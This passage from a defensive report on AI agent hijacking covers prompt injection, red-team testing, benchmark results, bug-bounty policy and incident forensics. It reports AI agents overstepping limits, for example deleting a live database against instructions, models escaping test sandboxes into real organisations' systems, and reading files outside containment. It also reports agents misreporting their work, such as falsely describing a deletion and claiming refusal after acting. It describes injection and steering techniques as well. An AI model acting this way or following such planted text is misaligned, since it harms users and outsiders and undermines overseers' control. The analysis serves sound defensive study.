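Cisco's second version also adds a category for agents that go wrong by themselves. It includes "goal drift", in which an agent replaces the goal it was given with a different one. Cisco counts the case as hijacking if the new goal can be traced to an external instruction, whether from a user, an attacker, a tool's response or a poisoned document, and as drift if it can't. Cisco separates the two because they require different controls and have different culprits.

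The rule works well when the records are good. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Cisco found no attacker and classed the event as "excessive agency", another kind of autonomy failure, in which an agent exceeds its authority.

Now suppose the office agent forwards the firm's price list from the mailbox to one of the firm's contacts. The employee had asked only for help with the week's meetings. The log shows that the agent sent the message, but the software didn't save the text of the emails the agent had read, and the firm deletes old mail after a month. Nobody can find an instruction to send the price list.

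Cisco's rule, read literally, classifies this case as drift, but the gap in the records fits an injection just as well as an error by the model. The word "identifiable" could mean that an instruction exists and somebody could in principle find it, or that an investigator has found it. Nobody can classify the case under the first reading, while under the second the classification depends on how long the firm keeps its email. The second reading also gives a firm that would rather blame the model than its own setup an incentive not to keep a record of the email.

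Incomplete records are probably common. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28 percent of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible human in all their systems. The survey didn't cover injected text, but a firm that can't tell which employee started a task is unlikely to recover a hidden line in an email. Even complete records for the day of the incident may miss the injection, since it may have arrived weeks earlier and been stored in the agent's memory.

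Sometimes the action itself is evidence that an attacker was involved. In the original example, the agent sent out a link to a working page for stealing passwords. A model that had merely drifted would have had no such page to link to, so an investigator could infer that somebody supplied the link, even without finding the email. The price list doesn't support a similar inference. If investigators do find a planted instruction, they still need to test whether the agent does the same thing without it before concluding that the instruction caused the action.

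The simplest improvement to Cisco's rule would be a third label, "undetermined", for cases where the records can't rule out an instruction. A firm with such a case should strengthen its defences against both injection and drift. The label would be needed less often if firms followed Cisco's advice to keep complete audit trails of messages, tool calls and the resulting changes.

### What each source of text can make the agent do

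A designer only needs to ask what each source of text that reaches the agent can cause it to do, not who will write the next malicious email. Surapani and colleagues provide a structure for this approach, which models authority instead of people.

The scheme has five layers for the parties to an agent's action. In the office example, the top layer is the employee, whose request is the source of legitimate authority. The second layer is the operator, which is the firm that chose the agent and gave it a login. The developer has no separate layer, and its standing instructions fit best in the operator's. The third layer is the main agent, which plans the work, and the fourth is any sub-agents it starts, such as one that reads and summarises messages. The bottom layer is the tools, here the mailbox and the calendar.

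Authority should narrow as it passes down through these layers. A sub-agent that summarises mail, for example, should not inherit the right to send it. Text, however, also travels up the layers, and the mailbox that the agent needs permission to use contains messages from strangers. An injection succeeds when the agent gives text from the bottom layer the authority of the employee at the top. The severity of a hijack therefore depends on how much authority the agent has at that moment, not on how cleverly the attacker wrote the text.

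In the office agent's original design, any text the model follows can trigger any action the tools allow, no matter who wrote it. The table shows a better division.

| Source of text | Layer | Who can write it | What it should be able to cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and settings | Operator | The developer and the firm | Limits on every task |
| The request | Human user | The employee | Reading mail and the calendar; sending messages about this week's meetings |
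| Incoming mail | Tool | Anyone who has the firm's address | A reply to the sender; a proposal to move a meeting the sender is attending |
| Calendar entries | Tool | Employees, and outsiders who send invitations | Nothing by themselves; they supply names and times for messages the employee asked for |
| Notes saved from earlier tasks | Tool | The agent, drawing on anything it has read | No more than the text the note came from |
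| A sub-agent's summary | Sub-agent | The sub-agent, drawing on the messages it has read | No more than the messages it summarises |

Incoming mail gets some authority because the agent would be useless otherwise. If a client writes to move a meeting, the employee wants the agent to handle it. But an email from one outsider should not cause the agent to send messages to other outsiders, and a rule against this would have stopped the phishing. The rule applies equally to a thief, a prankster and a client who pasted in the wrong text by accident, so the firm doesn't need to predict which of them will write.

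The table also shows a weakness that a list of adversaries would probably omit. An outsider could ask which other clients the firm is seeing that week, and the agent could answer in a permitted reply to the sender. Reading the calendar and replying to mail are each acceptable, but together they reveal the firm's client list. Surapani and colleagues therefore want checks to cover what the agent has already read as well as the action it proposes.

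Enforcing the table is harder than drawing it up, because the software has to identify which text prompted an action, and the model can't reliably report this. Surapani and colleagues propose that the software label every input by source, track which inputs could have influenced the current plan, and apply stricter rules to anything derived from untrusted ones. They also propose that an agent lose permission to send or change things once it has read untrusted content, until somebody authorises the action again. For the office agent, that could mean asking the employee to approve nearly every message, and people approve prompts without checking them when they come too often. Letting the agent reply to the sender without approval, as in the table, would avoid many of these requests but carry some risk.

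The location of the check also matters. A check close to the model can use information about the task, but the agent may be able to reach a tool by another route. The agent can't bypass a check at the mail service, but often the only information available there is whose login is being used. Surapani and colleagues recommend checks at several points. Their architecture comes from a review of 89 sources, and they say that none of its underlying principles is new. It helps a firm ask better questions, but the firm will still need some idea of likely attackers to decide which row of the table to deal with first.

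### Sellers and service providers

Some people who write text for other people's agents run ordinary businesses. A threat model limited to criminals will leave them out, though they may have more opportunities to reach agents than criminals do, since agents visit these businesses on purpose.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tests what a seller can achieve by writing instructions into the material about its own product. The seller can only add general directions for any agent that reads the page. It can't see the user's private information, change the facts about any product or give the agent new permissions. The directions tell the agent to keep the seller's product at the centre of the comparison, connect it to whatever the agent knows about the user, and offer help with the next step, such as a setup checklist. The agent combines the seller's product information with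 what it knows about the user, so it ends up writing a personal sales pitch that the seller could not have written.

The researchers built 144 test cases from 24 kinds of decision, including shopping, travel and choosing software. Each case had three options, one of them the seller's. An assistant running on GPT-5 recommended an option, and a second model played the user and decided whether to accept it. They repeated this in three existing test environments for proactive assistants, with six different models as the user. The table gives the share of cases in which the simulated user chose the seller's product, averaged over the six models.

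| Environment | Neutral product material | With the seller's instructions | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

The share rose in all 18 combinations of environment and user model. The personal connection seems to have mattered most. In PARE, with GPT-5 also playing the user, the instruction to favour the product raised acceptance to 43.8 percent, and the instruction to connect the product to the user's circumstances then raised it to 79.9 percent. Offers of help did not increase acceptance unless the pitch was also personal. In a separate test, the researchers showed the simulated user 43 saved recommendations again. Making the impersonal pitch about twice as long raised acceptance only from 55.8 to 60.5 percent, whereas a shorter personal pitch was accepted 90.7 percent of the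 time.

These figures come from simulated users, and real customers may be more suspicious or less attentive. The seller's product always met the user's core requirements, so the results don't cover selling people things they can't use. The largest increase, in PARE, may also have a partly innocent explanation. With neutral material, the assistant in PARE almost never connected the seller's product to the user's private notes. The assistant in ProPerSim, which receives such information automatically, did so in 36 percent of cases and had the smallest increase. Some of the increase in PARE may therefore come from the assistant starting to personalise its advice. A better assistant would have done that for all three products, whereas here the seller decided which one benefited.

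Wang and colleagues also ran 25 longer conversations in which the provider wanted the user to take on a commitment, such as an unpaid responsibility. The user could object, and the two sides had up to five exchanges. With GPT-5 in both roles, full agreement rose from two conversations (8 percent) to six (24 percent). The numbers are small, but the agent also continued to promote the provider's goal more often after the user had resisted.

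The Alibaba Cloud case involved a real service provider and a request for data. In early December 2026, a developer using the name ZengLeiPro reported that the Chinese company's official command-line tool had begun to return errors after about an hour of normal use. According to The Hacker News, some of the responses contained a long English text telling the agent that the service needed a "client attestation payload". The agent was asked for information that the developer's queries to the cloud service did not require: the computer's login name, the email address recorded in his code, his public IP address and the address of the project's code repository. The request also covered which agent and model he was using, and the agent's task, instructions, limits and tools.

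The developer sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. He checked that the responses came over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, which suggests that the service sent them, rather than someone tampering with the traffic. On 2 December, the company confirmed that it had sent them. It said they were a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by an agent's high rate of calls, and that it would use the details only for security. It also said that in future it would take such measures only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and would no longer send them as prompts. The explanation doesn't quite fit the developer's finding that a single request could trigger the text if it carried the tool's exact identifier, though his earlier heavy use may have marked his account. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

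### When steering becomes an attack

Every website is meant to influence its visitors, and much of what a service tells an agent is legitimate instruction. An agent should normally obey an error message that tells it to wait a minute and try again, even though the order comes from an outsider. A site owner who asks AI systems to stay away is making a request about their own site. A seller who praises a product is making claims for the agent to weigh, as a human reader would.

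A reasonable place to draw the line is at text meant to make the agent use the user's data, permissions or trust for the writer's purposes in a way the user hasn't agreed to. The seller's page in the experiment crosses this line because it directs how the agent uses private notes and whose interests shape its advice. As Wang and colleagues put it, a seller's permission to publish material about its product gives it no authority over the user's agent. Alibaba Cloud's text also crosses the line because it asked the agent for details about the user's computer and work.

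The customer was the person entitled to agree to share the information, and Alibaba Cloud could have blocked the requests and shown the customer a plain message asking for it. Instead, the company asked the agent, which had access to the information but no right to give it away. Alibaba Cloud could fairly reply that it was protecting its service and that a provider may require information from its customers. That good purpose is a reason to believe its promise about how it would use the data, but it doesn't replace the customer's consent.

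The harder objection is that users rarely say what they have agreed to. Someone who asks an agent to find a good laptop hasn't specified how far sellers may influence the search. A rough test is whether a seller's text would still work if the user read it first. An advertisement usually would, because people know what advertisements are for. An instruction to search the user's notes for reasons to buy would work much less well, and the developer who read Alibaba Cloud's text refused the request. The test separates these cases, but it is imperfect because plenty of harmless text written for machines would only puzzle a human reader.

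The writer's motive makes little difference to the design of the agent. The same row of the table covers a thief, a seller and a cloud company, and the same restriction stops all three. Motive matters more for what the firm does afterwards. Alibaba Cloud is a known company that responded to public criticism within days, whereas a complaint to a phisher would achieve nothing. Whether any of this is a crime is a separate question, and intent may matter a great deal there.

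### Protecting people outside the deployment

In the original example, the people who lose their passwords are the firm's contacts, who never chose the office agent and may not know it exists. A threat model that lists only the firm's own assets would miss this loss. The taxonomies cover outsiders to some extent. Truong-Le and colleagues count "affected data subjects", the people the data is about, among those with a stake in an agent's security, and Surapani and colleagues place data subjects in the top layer beside the user. But protecting the data the agent holds isn't enough to protect these contacts, because the passwords they type into a false page were never in the firm's system.

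The asset list should therefore include the contacts' accounts and money, and their trust in messages from the firm's address. An approval step protects these assets less than it seems to, because the employee who clicks "approve" bears little of the harm and can't consent for the people who do. Fixed limits on what the agent can send to outsiders are better. The software could refuse to put a link from one outsider's email into a message to another. That rule would sometimes block a useful link, but it would have stopped the phishing even if the model had followed the hidden text completely.

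The contacts may also have agents that read their mail. A message from the hijacked office agent could then carry an injection to the next firm from a trusted sender. To prevent this, the developer should treat outgoing mail as a trust boundary too, and keep the agent from copying strangers' unexamined text into the messages it sends.

The operator also needs to plan for recovery. It can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't take back a password that a contact has typed into a false page. The people harmed need a quick warning, and Truong-Le and colleagues include notifying those downstream among their recovery measures. For the office agent, this requires a record of every outsider it has written to and what it sent them, kept where the agent can't alter it. The firm also needs a way to reach those people without using the mailbox they have just learned to distrust.

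## What red-teamers should test, and on whose systems

Red-teamers test a threat model by attacking a system with its owner's permission and reporting what worked. To test the office agent, a red-teamer could play a dishonest employee who orders phishing messages, or an outsider who hides the same order in an email. Testers often run and score these exercises separately, but an agent can score well on both and still be easy to hijack.

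### Misuse tests, injection tests and the gap between them

In a misuse test, the tester plays the user. Anthropic describes a typical one in its September 2026 system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave the model, working as a coding agent, 61 requests that break the company's rules, such as requests for malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as analysing the results of a security test. It ran each one ten times. The model refused 90.3 percent of the forbidden requests and helped with 98.4 percent of the permitted ones. Testers need both numbers, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first.

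An injection test takes more setup. The tester gives the agent an innocent task, plants an instruction in something the agent will read, and checks whether the agent follows the planted instruction. The result is an attack success rate, the share of tests in which it does. Counting refusals would make little sense, because a good agent ignores the planted text and finishes the user's task.

The two tests measure different things and call for different remedies, so it is useful to keep them separate. A model's score on one does not predict its score on the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, but matched or beat its predecessor on every injection test.

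If a planted instruction is harmful in itself, testing that instruction alone can't show why the agent refused it. When an email tells the agent to install malware and the agent doesn't, it may have refused because the instruction didn't come from the user, or because it wouldn't install malware for anyone. A hijack can involve obeying the wrong person, doing something no one should ask for, or both. A two-by-two design can test these weaknesses separately by varying who gives the instruction and whether the act is harmful. In the table, a harmful act is one that the agent should refuse even when its own user asks.

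| | Harmless act | Harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised source | The employee asks the agent to send a client the meeting notes. The agent should do it. | The employee asks the agent to send clients a link to a page that steals passwords. The agent should refuse. |
| Unauthorised source | An outsider's email tells the agent to send another client the meeting notes. The agent should ignore it. | An outsider's email tells the agent to send clients a link to a page that steals passwords. The agent should ignore it. |

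Usefulness tests cover an employee's requests for meeting notes, and misuse tests cover the employee's requests for phishing. Injection tests concentrate on an outsider's requests for phishing. An outsider's request for an ordinary task, such as meeting notes, gets the least attention, although the $3 licence scam that Zscaler found on live websites works this way.

Suppose an agent obeys 2 percent of harmful planted instructions and 40 percent of harmless ones. A test that used only harmful instructions would make the agent look safe, because its protection would come from refusal training, which an attacker could avoid by asking for something ordinary. Testers can catch this problem by keeping the requested act the same and changing only who requests it. If the agent sends the notes in 95 of 100 runs when the employee asks, a drop to 40 when the request comes from a stranger's email would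 show that it makes some use of the source, while a rate of 95 in both cases would show that it makes no use of it.

Some testers have begun to run both kinds of attack on the same platform. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates more than 50 services, including PayPal and Slack, and contains 3,876 attacks. The attacker is either a third party who plants an instruction without the user's knowledge or the user, sometimes aided by planted text. Google's agent framework did worst against planted instructions, with an attack success rate of 55.7 percent. OpenClaw running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst against malicious users, at 59.6 percent. Even Claude Code, the most resistant agent, had a rate above 25 percent. The models date from early 2026 or before, so the rates are less useful now than the finding that some agents resisted planted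 instructions better and others resisted malicious users better.

In the same experiments, agents built with OpenAI's and Google's frameworks frequently carried out the harmful action and then replied with a refusal. A tester who read only the reply would have wrongly scored the test as a refusal. Chen and colleagues avoided this mistake by having software check the end result, such as whether money had left the account.

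In one attack, the attacker adds two items to the user's to-do lists: one to change the user's emergency contact, and another to pay that contact a deposit. Either could be a normal errand, but together they send the user's money to the attacker. Testers therefore have to judge harm over the whole task, even if each instruction seems harmless on its own.

Deciding who counts as authorised can also be difficult. *Agents of Chaos*, a red-teaming project with the same title as the taxonomy by Truong-Le and colleagues, includes cases where agents gave access to people who were not their owners. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. A test should therefore include strangers who claim to have permission, and they belong in the unauthorised row however convincing they sound.

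### From 11 to 81 percent

In January 2025, CAISI published experiments that still show much of what can go wrong in measuring hijacking. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test developed at ETH Zurich with four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, the chat service Slack and a bank. In each test, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent encounters data containing an attack. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking.

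Besides the phishing task, the testers added one in which the agent downloads and runs a program from an untrusted address, and others in which it sends out user data in bulk, such as all of the user's cloud files. AgentDojo had not covered these risks, so a firm would have learned nothing about them from a good score on the original test.

In the next experiment, red-teamers from the US centre and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others that they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the strongest existing attack. The model was the same, so the 11 percent rate was due as much to the weakness of the old attacks as to the strength of the model. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that a real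 attacker doesn't need to know much about the firm running the agent.

CAISI also tested repeated attacks. Across five planted tasks, the average success rate rose from 57 percent on the first try to 80 percent when testers made 25 tries at each.

That increase is smaller than it would be if every attack had the same chance of success on every try. If each try had an independent 57 percent chance of success, the chance of an attack failing 25 times in a row would be 0.43²⁵, or less than one in a billion, so practically every attack would have succeeded by the end.

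So either the chances differed or the tries weren't independent. Different chances could produce these figures. For example, if four tasks each succeeded about 71 percent of the time and the fifth never did, the average would be 57 percent on the first try and 80 percent after 25. The actual results were less extreme, but some tasks did succeed far more often than others. Dependence would have a similar effect, because a second try adds little if the model responds to the same text in nearly the same way each time. A real attacker could reword the text after each failure and might do better than 80 percent, unless somebody noticed the failures first.

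### Results from 2026

Newer models resist the older attacks much better, but the attack success rate still depends heavily on the test. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding setting, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and 78.6 percent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards on, the last figure was 57.1 percent. Here too, some attacks must have been more likely to succeed than others, because if every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, the success rate would have passed 78.6 percent by the eighth attempt.

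According to the September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested coding and computer use with an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, which had 200 attempts at each scenario. For browsing, Anthropic used attacks that testers had developed against an older Claude model, with ten attempts at each. The safeguards in the table are filters that inspect what the agent reads. In the browser test, a second filter checks what the agent is about to do.

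| Setting for Fable 5.1 | Safeguards against injection | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, earlier attacker | On | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | On | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | Off | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Computer use | On | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
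| Browser | Off | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Browser | On | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The success rate of attacks on this model can be accurately reported as 57 percent or zero, depending on which result is cited. The apparent benefit of the safeguards also depends on what is counted. Against the stronger attacker, they cut successful attempts by more than three quarters, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeded fell only from 38 to 36. The drop in successful attempts matters to a firm that expects an occasional hostile email, while the scenario count matters to a firm whose attacker will keep trying.

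Anthropic calls the coding test a stress test because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used for scoring, while real attackers rarely know the system they are attacking or get 200 attempts unnoticed. That is fair, but the 2025 experiments weaken the point a little, because attacks fitted to one setting worked in three others.

These results also provide the best argument for testing misuse and injection together. Fable 5.1 has a safeguard that routes hacking-related requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64 percent of requests went to the older model, and every successful attack came through its responses. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. A safeguard against malicious users had apparently made the product easier for outsiders to hijack. The comparison is imperfect because the safeguard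 may route the most dangerous requests to the older model, and on another benchmark the switch made no difference. Still, the safeguard would have passed a misuse test, and an injection test of Fable 5.1 alone would not have revealed the problem.

That other benchmark allows a rough comparison between companies. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from public competitions, favouring those that worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0 percent chance of success against Fable 5.1. Among other companies' leading models, the lowest rate was 9.2 percent, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24 and 53 percent. Gray Swan ran the tests, but the figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the comparison.

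Companies also choose what to emphasise in their own system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that the earlier card did disclose weaker resistance to injection, but criticises it for doing so quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Outside testers have their own interests too. PromptArmor, which sells AI security, advertises its *FrontierBreach* benchmark as the only known one with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If that claim is right, though, every other known benchmark had wrongly given the model a clean score.

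### A harmless email and a stolen file

An average also obscures which tasks the agent carried out. The five planted tasks behind the 57 percent figure ranged from sending a stranger an innocuous email to carrying out a complete extortion scheme. CAISI found that file theft succeeded less often than average, while running a malicious program, which can enable many further attacks, succeeded often.

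Suppose two agents are each tested on two attacks, one that tries to make them send a harmless email and one that tries to make them steal files. The first agent sends the email in 90 percent of tests and steals the files in 10 percent. The second does the reverse. Both average 50 percent, but the second is more dangerous. If stealing the files counts as 100 times worse than sending the email, the first agent scores 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 and the second scores 0.1 + 90 = 90.1.

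The weight of 100 is arbitrary, as any other weight would be. A combined score can also still hide a rare disaster behind many trivial successes. It would be better to publish the success rate for each planted task, next to a plain description of the damage and the people harmed. The table gives these descriptions for the five tasks, without the rates.

| Planted task | Likely damage | Who bears it | Can anyone undo it? |
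|---|---|---|---|
| Send a stranger a harmless email | Little, though it shows that strangers can steer the agent | Hardly anyone | Nothing to undo |
| Download and run a malicious program | Control of the user's computer | The user and the firm, then anyone the computer can reach | Partly; cleaning the computer doesn't recover stolen data |
| Send a stranger a login code | Loss of an account | The account holder | Often, if someone notices quickly |
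| Send phishing messages to everyone the user is meeting | Stolen passwords | The firm's contacts | Rarely |
| Steal the five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom | Disclosure and loss of files | The user, the firm and the people the files are about | A backup restores the files, but not their secrecy |

The column for who bears the damage matters because the party that pays for the test usually isn't the one that suffers most. A firm that scores only its own losses could reasonably rank the login code above the phishing messages, while its contacts would do the reverse. A firm could set a limit on harm to each group, and decline to release an agent that can do serious and irreversible harm to outsiders, even if its average score is good.

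Some recent results include severity. Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks on its models by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. PromptArmor built its benchmark around serious consequences, including data theft and ransomware. Neither approach is enough by itself. Testing only for serious consequences would miss an agent that obeys strangers in small matters, and small matters can add up, as the two to-do items did.

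### What Microsoft's testers found in a year

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team published a list of ways agents fail, based largely on interviews and predictions. After another year of attacking agents in use, the team published a second version in June 2026, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, which describes seven new types of failure.

Some of the additions concern where instructions can enter. Agents now take plug-ins and tool descriptions from third parties, and the model reads these descriptions, so they can carry instructions without containing malicious code. Agents that operate a screen can also read text in an image that a person would overlook. Others concern influence that builds up. An attacker may place information early in a long session that affects the agent's later decisions, or may redirect its goal with instructions that seem to belong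 to the task. One agent may also mislead another about its permissions. The last addition covers agents that reveal how they work, such as which tools they have.

The testers' most reliable attack was planting instructions in outside content. They often combined this with the agent's memory, because a single planted instruction could be stored there and affect later sessions. They got past human approval of the agent's actions more consistently than any other safeguard.

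Perhaps the most useful finding for anyone designing a test is that many of the most damaging attacks by Microsoft's testers depended on the agent disclosing its tools and internal rules, which the testers often got just by asking. Such a leak is mainly an embarrassment in a simple chatbot, and a tester scoring one answer at a time would rate it low. But the severity of a step depends on what it makes possible, so testers need to follow an attack to its end before they score it.

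Information that biases a later decision is also a problem for the two-by-two design, which assumes that each test contains an identifiable request, because the attacker may never make one. The agent reads something misleading, and twenty steps later it makes a bad choice for its own user. Testers can still measure the effect, but they have to run the whole session both with and without the misleading text. Microsoft warns that tests of the model alone won't reveal such failures.

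Its account rates the failures as frequent or very frequent but gives no counts, so readers can't tell how much more common one is than another. Other evidence supports what it says about the danger from tools. Chen and colleagues found that instructions in tool descriptions and in "skills", which are add-on instructions for particular jobs, generally succeeded more often than instructions in the emails and pages that an agent reads. Microsoft also mentions 336 malicious plug-ins in the marketplace for OpenClaw. A red team that plants instructions only in emails is therefore probably testing the route that is better defended.

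### Who accepts the report

A tester who finds a weakness has to tell somebody who can fix it. infosecge's *Comment and Control* describes how Aonan Guan, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong used one family of injections, delivered through ordinary GitHub features, to compromise coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft-owned GitHub. The weakness therefore concerned three companies, each with its own policy on what counts as a security flaw.

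Those policies matter most in bug bounties, programmes in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks when it opened its first programme in 2023. Anthropic began offering payments in 2024 for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests. Google's programme for AI products, launched in October 2025, covered attacks that make one change a victim's account or leak private data, but not jailbreaks. Microsoft treated EchoLeak, the attack on its Copilot assistant, as a conventional vulnerability. Companies revise these terms often, so a tester should check the current ones before starting.

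If a company accepted every injection that an agent obeys, it would receive thousands of reports of agents adding a silly word to a summary. Accepting only injections that lead to a harmful action brings fewer and more useful reports, but it discourages testers from reporting early signs, such as an agent sending a stranger a harmless email or listing its tools. A sensible compromise would be to accept a harmless action as proof when the same method could plausibly produce a harmful one. Testers would then have no reason to steal real files to prove that an attack works. Jailbreaks belong in a separate programme because the attacker is the user and different people need to fix them.

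Some people would still have nobody to report to. A contact who receives a phishing message from the office agent sees only the firm's address, and may not know that an agent was involved, let alone which company made the agent. Someone who finds a web page with planted instructions has found an attack, but not a flaw in any one product. A weakness may also come from a combination of products. An agent, a mail service and a plug-in can together leak a client list even when each behaves as its maker intended, so each maker can truthfully say that its own product works.

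When testers find a flaw in an agent built on a downloadable model, the model's publisher can improve the next version but can't repair the copies that firms already run. A small developer may not reply at all, as Adnan Khan found when he wrote to Cline. The firm that deploys an agent could help by publishing an address for reports and passing on what it receives, since it is usually the only party an outsider can identify.

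### Tests that reach other people's systems

Injection tests easily spread beyond their target. Anthropic points out that the same email sent to a thousand inboxes hijacks every agent that falls for it, and the sender doesn't need to choose a victim. A test page on the public web can also reach agents that the tester didn't choose. One of the few data-stealing injections Google found in its web search was a website author's experiment, and any agent that visited the page could have become a test subject.

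Tests of what a model can do to other systems have gone further wrong, harming organisations that were not taking part in any test. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the working systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed records of its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had reached the internet in tests that used outside companies' environments and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

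Containment can also fail on a smaller scale during a test. Anthropic's September card reports that an outside partner found Fable 5.1 reading files outside its closed test environment. Anthropic considers the case relatively mild, but its own evaluations had not detected it.

Cutting tests off from the internet makes them safer but less realistic, which matters for agents whose job is to deal with outsiders. Simulated services recover some of the realism. Chen and colleagues copied the interfaces of real mail, calendar and payment services, so an agent could "pay" an attacker without money moving. The work took 17 specialists more than 16,000 hours over 20 months. A small firm can't match that, but it could use their open-source platform.

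A safe test of the office agent needs only a few accounts. The red-teamer can own the mailbox that sends the planted email, the mailbox the agent reads, and the addresses of all the invented clients, and can fill the files with made-up data. The mail server should refuse to deliver to any other address, because telling the agent to stay inside the test would rely on the obedience being tested. Someone should read the test records soon afterwards, so that any outsider who does get a strange message promptly receives an explanation.

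### Legal protection for testers

Careful testers can still break the law. In the United States, the main risk is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, which also lets private parties sue for losses. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, explained that some appeals courts read the law so broadly that breaking a website's terms of service could violate it, while others required the person to get past a technical barrier. They expected the Supreme Court to choose a narrower reading, and it did in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

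That decision helps a tester who has a legitimate account and only asks a model awkward questions. Siva Kumar and colleagues had already concluded that tricking a model into a wrong answer through ordinary queries was unlikely to create liability, because it neither bypasses a barrier nor damages the system. But they were writing about models that classify images or files. A hijacked agent may delete a document or open someone else's mailbox, so the tester can't say the only result was a wrong answer.

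In 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. The policy requires testers to design their work to avoid harm to individuals and the public, so a test with invented clients fits it much better than a planted page that any agent might read. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a company or person who suffers a loss can still sue, and other countries have their own laws.

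Many companies promise not to take legal action against testers who follow their rules. Such a promise covers only what the company has the right to permit. The office agent's developer can authorise attacks on its own software, but it can't give permission on behalf of the firm whose mailbox the agent uses, the email service, or the clients who receive the messages. A tester who wants to use live accounts therefore needs written agreement from each party whose systems the agent could reach, and an agent with open internet access could reach almost anyone's systems.

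## Telling a hijack from a malicious order or a fault of the model

An investigator has to work backwards from the harm, whereas the testers in a red-team exercise know which email contains the planted instruction because they wrote it. Suppose one of the office agent's contacts complains to the firm about a message with a link to a fake login page. The log confirms that the agent sent the message with its mail tool. The employee may have ordered it, a stranger's text may have caused it, or the model may have done it without anyone asking. The tool call looks the same in all three cases, so the investigator needs other evidence to tell them apart.

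| Evidence | If the user ordered the act | If planted text caused it | If the model went wrong by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's full request | Asks for the act, or for steps that lead to it | Asks for something harmless | Asks for something harmless |
| What the agent read before acting | Nothing that calls for the act | Text that calls for the act or makes it seem necessary | Nothing that calls for the act |
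| Origin of the link, address or amount | The user | Outside text | Invented, or taken from the wrong record |
| Repeated runs without the suspect text | The act continues | The act stops or becomes much rarer | The act continues at about the same rate |

### What the log leaves out

Ordinary logs often lack most of this evidence. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes logs that record a database call but omit what the agent asked for and what came back. In another example from the paper, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent worked normally or found a way round the policy. More entries of the same kind don't help if they all omit the field needed to answer the question. For a suspected hijack,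 that field is usually the text the agent had read.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, and how retrieved information influenced the agent's decisions. Software can record most of these as they occur, but no component of the agent observes that influence directly, so someone has to work it out by experiment.

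Even a log that narrows down the cause may not show where the bad text entered. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an analyst investigating a false research report that a user received from GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent. The model might have invented the error, or somebody might have manipulated the web pages it read or tampered with its document collection. The analyst could use the log to rule out the model and the web pages, but not to identify the document. That left 1,518 function calls in the program's code through which the false content might have entered. The paper's tool narrowed such lists to the correct call in eight attack incidents. However, it covers only applications whose code fixes the order of the steps, so it does not cover the office agent, where the model decides what to do next.

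The log may also come from someone with an interest in what it shows. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for collecting evidence about groups of agents, starts from the problem that "the record is produced by the suspects". A hijacked agent that can write to its own log could alter it, and so could a firm that expects a lawsuit. Cryptographic signatures and links between entries make later changes detectable and add little delay. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for checking each action and writing a tamper-evident record.

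### Asking the agent

Asking the agent why it sent the message would be quicker, but its answer is weak evidence. Replit's coding agent, which deleted a live database in July 2025, also misreported what it had done. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) explains that a model generates an explanation the same way it generates its other output, without access to information about how it reached the decision.

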